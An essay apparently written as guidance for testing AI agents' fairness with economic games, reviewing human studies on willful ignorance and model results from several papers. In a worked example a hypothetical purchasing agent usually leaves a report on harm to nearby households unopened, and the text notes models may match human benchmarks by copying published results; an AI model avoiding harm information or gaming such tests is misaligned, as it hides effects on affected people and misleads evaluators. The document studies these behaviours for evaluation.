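The median rate of avoidance is stable, but the rates range from 16% to 73%. In his experiment on norms, Hua wanted to tell participants how common avoidance was in similar studies, and he could truthfully say 10%, 30% or 70%. The 30% and 70% figures came from a single study, in which people avoided the information much more when they could also choose an option on the same screen. However, an earlier study found almost identical rates with one screen and with two.

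The effect of hiding payoffs also depends on who the other player is. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, hiding them raised selfish choices by about 21 points when the other player supported the opposing party and 32 points when they supported the same one. About two thirds of participants avoided the information in each case, so similar rates of avoidance can occur with quite different effects on fairness.

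In some settings, the effect doesn't appear. Grossman and Hua list null results from a Norwegian sample, donation decisions and games based on trust. *No Moral Wiggle Room in an Experimental Corruption Game* reports another null result, for bribery. The norm against selfishness may be less settled there than in a dictator game, so people may have less need for an excuse.

#### How many people are looking for an excuse?

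Vu and Margarita Leib argue that inattention can't be the whole explanation. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, they report that people who chose to reveal the payoffs were seven percentage points more likely to choose altruistically than people who saw them from the start. If people who didn't reveal the payoffs had failed to do so purely by accident, the two groups should behave alike.

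Their figures let us estimate who stayed ignorant. Suppose 55 of 100 people would choose altruistically with full information. Sixty of the 100 reveal the payoffs, and 62% of these, about 37 people, choose altruistically. The 40 who don't look then include about 18 who would have been altruistic with full information and 22 who would have been selfish anyway. If all 40 take the selfish option, altruistic choices fall from 55 to 37, close to the reported fall from 55% to 39%.

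(The article also gives 60% as the share of ignorant participants whose choice was selfish in the conflict game. Combined with the rates for people who looked, that would put altruistic choices at about 54%, so at least one of the figures must mean something else.)

The information was useless to the 22 selfish people, so their behaviour can be explained without assuming they wanted an excuse. They alone are enough to produce the seven-point difference. The dispute is about the other 18, who may have wanted an excuse or just not bothered to click. The pooled data rule out purely accidental ignorance, but they can't show how many of the 18 had each reason.

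The link with guilt in the 20-country experiment has the same problem. People more prone to guilt than shame showed a larger difference between full and hidden information, which fits the idea that they avoid the information to avoid guilt. But they were also more altruistic in general, so inattention would reduce their altruistic choices more. Suppose 80% of one group and 40% of another choose fairly when informed. If 40% of each group fails to click through inattention, fair choices fall by 32 points in the first group and 16 in the second.

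tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, addressed this by having the same people make several decisions. Their 878 online participants divided money in three situations, each once with full information and once with a payoff hidden behind a button. In the first, they divided money between themselves and a charity. In the second, they divided it between two charities, one option being fairer and the other giving more in total. The third also involved two charities, but one option was better for one of them and no worse for the other.

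| Who receives the money | Left the payoff hidden | Change in choices when the payoff could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Participant and charity | 22.5% | 12.1 points |
| Two charities, with a trade-off | 20.4% | 12.5 points |
| Two charities, no trade-off | 13.5% | 5.7 points |

Participants avoided the information almost as often when their own money wasn't at stake, and it changed their choices by about the same amount. They couldn't have been looking for an excuse to keep money they were never going to receive. The researchers suggest that some people dislike making trade-offs and avoid the information because, without it, one option looks better.

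They also looked for people who left the payoff hidden only when their own money was at stake, and who chose selfishly only when the payoff could stay hidden. These people made up 21% of those who left it hidden when their own money was at stake. Exley and Kessler's simpler method gives 9% on the same data, below the 14 to 34% in their own studies.

These estimates are rough, partly because tho Pesch and colleagues sorted people using only one decision per condition, so a single careless choice could put someone in the wrong group. Avoidance was also unusually low in their sample, and less altruistic participants were more likely to drop out. But even by the highest of the three estimates, most of the avoidance has other causes. The excuse explanation probably holds for some people, but a tester shouldn't assume it holds for everyone who doesn't click.

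### When to compare a model with people

The following table sums up how well each result holds.

| Result | Does the behaviour recur? | Does its size recur? | Does the usual explanation survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers well above the minimum in ultimatum games | Yes | Roughly, under standard instructions | Mostly, as a mixture of fairness and fear of rejection |
| Giving in dictator games | Yes, if dictators can only give | No | Partly, since some people give under social pressure |
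| Third-party punishment | Yes, in the standard game | No | Disputed |
| Less fairness when payoffs are hidden | Usually | Only roughly, at 16 to 20 points on average | Partly, since inattention and dislike of trade-offs also contribute |

A human figure is most useful when people and the model face the same instructions, options and stakes. Polachek and colleagues used Andersen's instructions, so the right human benchmark for their ultimatum offers is Andersen's 19%, not the usual 40%. The model they label Opus 4.1 offered 18.8%. It looks stingy next to the pooled average and almost perfectly human next to people who read similar instructions. (The comparison still isn't exact, because the model also played at a higher stake and answered a hypothetical question.)

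If no such match exists, the tester should compare the model with the range of human results. Individual studies found that people avoided the information between 16% and 73% of the time, so a model that avoided it 60% of the time would be well within the human range. It would look clearly unlike people if the tester treated all 3,332 participants in Grossman and Hua's count as one population, because the margin of error on their 45% avoidance rate would then be less than two percentage points.

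#### Why a match doesn't reveal the motive

In the experiment by tho Pesch and colleagues, the option to stay ignorant changed participants' choices by about the same amount whether or not they could gain from it. Only those who could gain had any use for an excuse, so even among people, effects of similar size are weak evidence of the same motive.

A model can produce the same number as people in a very different way. Suppose a model reveals the payoffs in 60% of runs, chosen effectively at random, and chooses fairly in 55% of the runs where it knows them. Without the information, it takes the larger payoff. Its fair choices then fall from 55% with full information to 33% when the payoffs start hidden. That 22-point drop is close to the average across the 20 countries, but it doesn't come from avoiding guilt, and whether the model reveals the payoffs doesn't depend on the other player. A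 model could also match people because it learned the published averages, and in that case a closer match would be more suspicious.

A mismatch is equally hard to interpret. A model that always clicks may care about the other player more than people do, or it may just click out of habit, and we can't tell which by comparing it with the human rate of 45%.

#### Comparing the agent with itself

A tester can often do without a human benchmark by changing one feature of the game and comparing how the same agent behaves in each version. Suppose an agent leaves a payoff hidden in 40% of runs when its principal's money is at stake and in 5% when both payoffs go to charities. If the two prompts are otherwise the same and the result holds across wordings, the principal's stake accounts for most of the avoidance. That conclusion would hold whether people avoided the information 16% or 73% of the time.

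The design by tho Pesch and colleagues is easy to adapt for this purpose. The version with two charities and no trade-off shows how often the agent misses useful information when it has nothing to gain and no difficult choice to avoid. Adding a trade-off between the charities shows whether a difficult choice reduces clicking, and then putting the principal's money at stake shows whether self-interest reduces it further. Unlike a person, an agent can face each version hundreds of times in separate conversations, without remembering the others or dropping out.

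Human experiments are still useful for deciding what to vary. Drawing on the dispute over third-party punishment, a tester can let the agent reward as well as punish, show it a single act instead of a list, and hide its decision from the victim. The tester can add these changes one at a time, which Pedersen and colleagues didn't do with people. If the agent's punishment rate falls from 60% to 17% when it can also reward, it had been punishing mostly because it lacked alternatives, whatever the correct human rate is.

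## Reading the tests together

An agent that splits money evenly in one game could do so for any of the four reasons. Comparing its behaviour across games narrows them down, provided the tester has worked out beforehand how an agent with each reason would play.

### What each explanation predicts

The table uses four simplified agents, all of which prefer more money to less. The strategic agent cares only about its own money. The intrinsic agent also dislikes having more than others (β = 0.6) but doesn't mind having less (α = 0). The norm-follower splits money the way people usually do, refuses unfair offers, punishes unfairness and avoids knowingly harming anyone. The obedient agent has an instruction to split money evenly, which it follows literally, and otherwise acts like the strategic agent.

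Asterisks mark predictions that two or more agents share. In the row on useless gifts, the daggers mark a separate pair.

| Test | Strategic | Intrinsic | Norm-following | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer gap | Positive | None* | None* | None* |
| Offer when acceptance is certain | Almost nothing | Half* | Half* | Half* |
| Response to a low offer | Accepts* | Accepts* | Rejects | Accepts* |
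| Seeing a stranger treated unfairly | Keeps its money* | Keeps its money* | Pays to punish | Keeps its money* |
| Hidden payoffs | Doesn't look* | Looks | Doesn't look* | Doesn't look* |
| New story with different customs | No change* | No change* | Follows the new custom | No change* |
| Fairness instruction removed | No change* | No change* | No change* | Gives nothing |
| Gift the other party can't use | Nothing* | Nothing* | Half† | Half† |

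Each agent differs from the other three in at least one row. The offer gap and the offer when acceptance is certain identify the strategic agent, and hidden payoffs identify the intrinsic one. Rejection, punishment and a change of custom identify the norm-follower, and only the obedient agent behaves differently when the tester removes the instruction. A tester who ran only the dictator and ultimatum games could rule out the strategic explanation but couldn't choose among the other three.

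Real agents fit the columns less neatly. If the intrinsic agent also disliked being behind (α = 1), it would reject low offers like the norm-follower. Some norms require people to find out whom they might harm, so a norm-follower might look at the hidden payoffs. An agent that recognises the games could reproduce almost any column by copying published results, so the tester needs disguised versions.

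### One agent, eight results

Suppose a tester runs a purchasing agent through every test in the table, using many wordings of each game. The agent passes the comprehension questions and reliably chooses $60 over $40. It offers 48% in the ultimatum game, gives 46% as a dictator and offers 47% when acceptance is certain. It accepts $20 out of $100 in 95% of runs and pays to punish unfairness to a stranger in 6%. Its gifts barely change in stories where people would approve of keeping more, and they are still 45% after the tester removes an instruction to be fair.

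To see how far each result should move the conclusion, we start by giving each of the four explanations a probability of 25%. After each result, we multiply each probability by the chance of seeing that result if the explanation were true, then rescale the four numbers to add up to 100%. Because real agents are noisy, we set that chance at 0.8 when the table predicts the result and 0.2 when it doesn't. An agent that wants only money would hardly ever give half of it away, so we set the chance of that result at 0.02 under that explanation.

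| After this result | Strategic | Intrinsic | Norm-following | Obedient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives half when nobody can refuse | 1% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Accepts low offers | 1% | 44% | 11% | 44% |
| Doesn't pay to punish | 1% | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Ignores local customs | 1% | 49% | 1% | 49% |
| Still gives without the instruction | 2% | 77% | 1% | 19% |
| Leaves the report on harm closed | 5% | 46% | 3% | 46% |
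| Gives hours the other team can't use | under 1% | 19% | 5% | 76% |

The offer gap and the offer under certain acceptance share one line because both tests remove the risk of refusal, so counting them separately would count nearly the same evidence twice.

After five lines, the tester would probably call the agent intrinsically fair. But in the hidden-payoff test, the agent opens the report on harm to nearby households in only 30% of runs, compared with 90% for the placebo report. That lowers the probability of the intrinsic explanation from 77% to 46%. It barely raises the probability of the strategic explanation, because a selfish agent wouldn't have given away half in the dictator game.

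The tester should look for an ordinary explanation before accepting this result. If the agent had run out of tool calls, the closed report would be poor evidence, and the estimate should go back to 77%. Suppose instead that the agent had calls left, and that it also gives away 44% of the microscope hours when the other team has no use for them. The probability of the intrinsic explanation then drops to 19%, and obedience becomes the most likely explanation. Removing the instruction didn't stop the gifts, so the agent may have learned to split things evenly in training. The tester could next have the principal ask the agent to keep as much as possible.

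The values of 0.8 and 0.2 are judgements. With 0.9 and 0.1, the probability of the intrinsic explanation would fall from 88% to 45% and then 10%, so it would start higher and fall more steeply than with 0.8 and 0.2. The calculation also assumes that one of the four explanations is true, although an agent can have several motives at once.

### Do generosity and enforcement go together?

Few researchers have run several of these games on the same models. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado ran six games on five pairs of models, 100 times per game. One model in each pair answers directly and the other reasons first. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3-30B pairs each use a single model with extended thinking switched off and on. The other three pairs consist of separately released models.

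The table leaves out the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. In the column "Punishes for itself", the model has given its partner 50 points and received nothing back. In the last column, one participant has taken points from another. In both cases, the model can give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender.

| Model | Dictator gift | Minimum acceptable offer | Punishes for itself | Punishes for a stranger |
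|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.6% | 10.0% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42.0% | 6.8% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 9.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 29.7% | 7.6% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.8% | 10.0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 27.6% | 21.9% | 79% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 20.1% | 92% | 97% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 32.1% | 22.1% | 74% | 100% |
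| Qwen3-30B | 50.0% | 27.5% | 96% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 9.9% | 21.2% | 57% | 59% |

In all five pairs, the reasoning version gave less and punished less on its own behalf. The other two measures of enforcement gave mixed results. In the DeepSeek and Claude pairs, the reasoning version demanded more as a responder and punished slightly more on a stranger's behalf, even though it was less generous as a dictator. The paper's abstract concludes that reasoning consistently reduces both cooperation and norm enforcement, but the results support the claim about cooperation much better than the claim about enforcement.

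Across the ten models, dictator gifts and punishment on a stranger's behalf correlate at 0.53, but this falls to 0.11 without the thinking version of Qwen, which is low on both. Gifts and minimum acceptable offers correlate at −0.29. Any of these correlations could easily be due to chance, because there are only ten models and they are related. Six of them also punished on a stranger's behalf at least 97% of the time, which leaves little variation to explain.

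Individual models are more informative. GPT-4o gave half in 99% of dictator games, which in Fehr and Schmidt's formula requires a β of at least 0.5. Its average minimum acceptable offer of 10% implies an α of about 0.125. When it watches the theft, it has 100 points, the thief 130 and the victim 50. Punishing changes its utility by

−6 + 12α + 3β

which is negative at α = 0.125 for any β below 1. GPT-4o should therefore never have punished, yet it did so 98% of the time. A norm such as "share equally, and don't let people steal" fits better than a fixed dislike of inequality.

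GPT-4o also punished far more often on a stranger's behalf than on its own, whereas in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiments, victims punished about twice as much as observers. The comparison isn't exact, because the stranger had points taken, while GPT-4o's own partner had only failed to give. Still, a tester who had seen only one of the two punishment games would have badly misjudged the model.

These results can't separate strategic from intrinsic giving. Li and Shirado's prompts describe future interaction as uncertain to avoid end-of-game effects. A model could therefore give points in the hope of getting some back later, even in the dictator game.

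In people, too, helping and punishing seem to be partly separate. Till Weber and colleagues found no correlation within individuals between the tendency to reward cooperation and the tendency to punish defection, regardless of future benefits, so neither is a good guide to the other. Some evolutionary theories of cooperation require the two to form a single trait, but *Decoupling cooperation and punishment in humans* (2021) concludes that punishment isn't altruistic.

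### The same games across providers and generations

Affonso covers more models and games. Sixteen mostly cheaper models played each other, with five trials for each game and pairing, while nine frontier models played only against fixed programs, such as one that copies its partner's last move. The paper's main result is about cooperation, measured over ten games, including several versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. It doesn't report dictator gifts or third-party punishment separately.

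Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. It also changed sharply between model generations, rising at some companies and falling at others.

| Company | Older model | Middle model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

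A diagnosis of one model may therefore not hold for the next release. When they played against the same fixed programs, GPT-5.3 cooperated 23% of the time and GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

The closest thing to enforcement in these figures is how models treat a partner who has just defected. Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its partner cooperated and 4.5% after its partner defected. A generous agent that also enforces a norm might behave this way, but so might a purely strategic one, because refusing to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma raises the model's payoff in that round and so isn't a sacrifice.

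Affonso also found little connection between how much models cooperated in other games and how much they demanded when bargaining with each other. On average, they demanded between 32% and 51% of the money. This is another reason not to infer an agent's offers from its cooperation in repeated games.

### Was fairness that falls with reasoning less intrinsic?

The drops in dictator giving suggest that the generous answer was a habit, which the model abandons once it considers its preferences. Two of the pairs are clean comparisons because only the thinking mode changed. In those pairs, Claude's average gift fell by 9 points and Qwen's by 40.

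Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason step by step in a public goods game, where contributing 100 points returns 50 to the contributor. It contributed in 96% of runs when it answered in a single step and in 33% when it wrote 15 steps. In one five-step example, the last step was about uncertainty and maximising self-interest. The prompt never told the model to maximise its own points, so it may have adopted that goal while reasoning instead of revealing one it already had.

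A second method was to ask GPT-4o to reflect on its first answer and respond again. This cut the cooperation rate by 57.7%, but a request to answer again may suggest that the first answer was wrong. Asking the model to reconsider selfish first answers, as a control, would show whether reflection reduces generosity or just makes the model switch answers.

Reasoning can also change how well a model understands the game. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) used a harmony game, in which cooperating is a player's best choice whatever the partner does. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated every time, while earlier models without reasoning did not show the same understanding. Some of the generosity of non-reasoning models in complicated games may therefore come from confusion. Confusion explains less of the generosity in the dictator game,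 where the model only has to understand that it loses whatever it gives away.

Another possibility is that reasoning helps a model recall what people do in experiments. DeepSeek-V3 gave nearly half, while DeepSeek-R1 gave an average of 27.6%, with a standard deviation of only about 4 points. R1's average is almost exactly the published human average of 28%. The match could be a coincidence, but it makes R1's smaller gift poor evidence of what R1 prefers.

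Reasoning does not always reduce cooperation. In Affonso's games, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without thinking and 39.3% with it, and DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than V3. Most of these games were repeated, so cooperating could benefit the player, and the standard models usually wrote some text about their choice, which makes them less different from the reasoning models. In *Sparks of Rationality*, inducing sadness raised dictator gifts across the thinking models but had less consistent effects in the others. Reasoning may partly amplify whatever consideration the prompt brings up.

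By the definition used here, an agent's fairness is more intrinsic when its giving depends more on whether the other party benefits, regardless of the gift's size. Suppose an agent that answers directly gives 50% whether or not the other party can use it. When it reasons first, it gives 30% if the gift is useful and nothing if it isn't. Reasoning has reduced its giving but made its fairness more intrinsic, because the other party's benefit now affects what it gives. If it instead gave 30% whether or not the gift was useful, reasoning would only have replaced one customary split with another.

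Lower giving isn't necessarily better strategy either. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups gained an average of 3,932 points in total, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, but adding more o1 models lowered the group's earnings. The models didn't know how long the game would last, so an agent good at raising its own payoff might have tried harder to keep its partners cooperating.

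### Looking for a common cause inside a model

If one internal pattern drives an agent's choices in several games, those choices are more than separate habits. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Shuhuai Zhang and colleagues looked for such a pattern in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that are easier to interpret.

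To avoid depending on one wording, they added eight variations of the "generous" and "selfish" dictator prompts, using different sums and words such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". They kept the features that differed in the same direction in every pair, then selected the 2,048 with the strongest differences, or 0.024% of all the features in the model.

Next, they kept the "generous" prompt but set some of these features to their values under the "selfish" prompt. Doing this to a group that was more active in tasks such as arithmetic and logic lowered gifts by 10.3 points. Doing it to an equally large random set of candidates from outside the two classified groups lowered gifts by only 0.6 points. The features in the first group therefore help cause the gifts, at least under these prompts.

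The steering vector built from these features shifted ultimatum offers and minimum acceptable offers but barely changed answers to numerical puzzles. It had an even larger effect in the trust game, where the model sent 16.4% without steering, 43.2% with generous steering and 2.8% with selfish steering.

A common cause means that an agent's behaviour in one game can help predict its behaviour in another, but also that the results aren't fully independent evidence. The calculation for the purchasing agent treated each new result as independent when updating the odds. If one pattern controls both the agent's dictator gifts and its responses to low offers, the tester should change the probabilities less than that calculation did.

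The shared pattern could still fit any of the explanations, although its effect on minimum acceptable offers points towards a rule of equal division. The researchers found the features by changing a persona word, so the features may reflect how the model plays a character. It could do that consistently across several games without having the character's preferences itself.

The personas' effects support this caution. With no persona, the model gave 46.4%. The generous persona raised this by only 2.7 points, while the selfish one lowered it by 24.3. The vector therefore mostly describes what changes when the model plays a selfish persona, and the model's ordinary behaviour may have other causes. A tester could check this by switching off the features under the neutral prompt and seeing whether the gift changes.

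It might even be a pattern for choosing numbers. Of the features that Zhang and colleagues could link to strategy words, 67.4% promoted words associated with self-interest, such as "zero" and "minimal", and the rest promoted words such as "split" and "equal". A pattern that moved answers between the bottom and the middle of the allowed range would produce much the same results in all these games. The numerical puzzles don't rule this out, because each has one correct answer and no range to divide.

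A better placebo would ask the model to divide $100 between two accounts of its own. The dictator games with multipliers could also help, because a model that wants to equalise the payoffs should give $20 when the experimenter quadruples the gift and $80 when the recipient gets only a quarter of it. A model that tends to choose the middle of the range would give $50 in both.

Researchers could also search for features without using a persona word, by comparing prompts in which the other party can use the gift with prompts in which they can't. Features that respond to this difference, and that change the gift when researchers alter them, would be much closer to what intrinsic fairness means.

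### What to put in a report

A reader should be able to disagree with the tester's diagnosis by going back to the results. That requires at least the following:

- The exact model version, date, temperature and reasoning setting. Qwen's average gift was 50% or 10% depending on whether thinking was on.
- Every prompt in full, including the system prompt. The report should say whose money was at stake, whether the agent knew the game was one-shot, and which choices it could make. *Sparks of Rationality* is a good model here, because its dictator test records the allowed choices on every trial and covers every pot from $5 to $15 in whole dollars.
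- The comprehension checks, the test of whether the agent wants the money, and the number of refusals and unusable answers in each condition.
- Results for each game separately. A combined fairness score would hide that GPT-4o punishes thieves but accepts low offers. The report should also show how often the agent chose nothing, half and everything.
- The agent's acceptance schedule, alongside its ultimatum offers.
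- The number of independently written stories, with margins of error based on that number.
- The predictions the tester wrote down beforehand, and any tests that didn't go ahead. Affonso, for example, discloses that the planned cover stories and goal framings weren't run at scale.
- The explanations that survive, and a result that would change the tester's mind.

In the conclusion, the tester should describe behaviour before naming a motive. For the purchasing agent, the tester could write that it gives about 45% when nobody can refuse, gives nearly as much when the gift is useless, and usually leaves a report on possible harm unopened. A company deciding whether to let the agent choose its suppliers can use that description even if it disagrees with the 19% figure.
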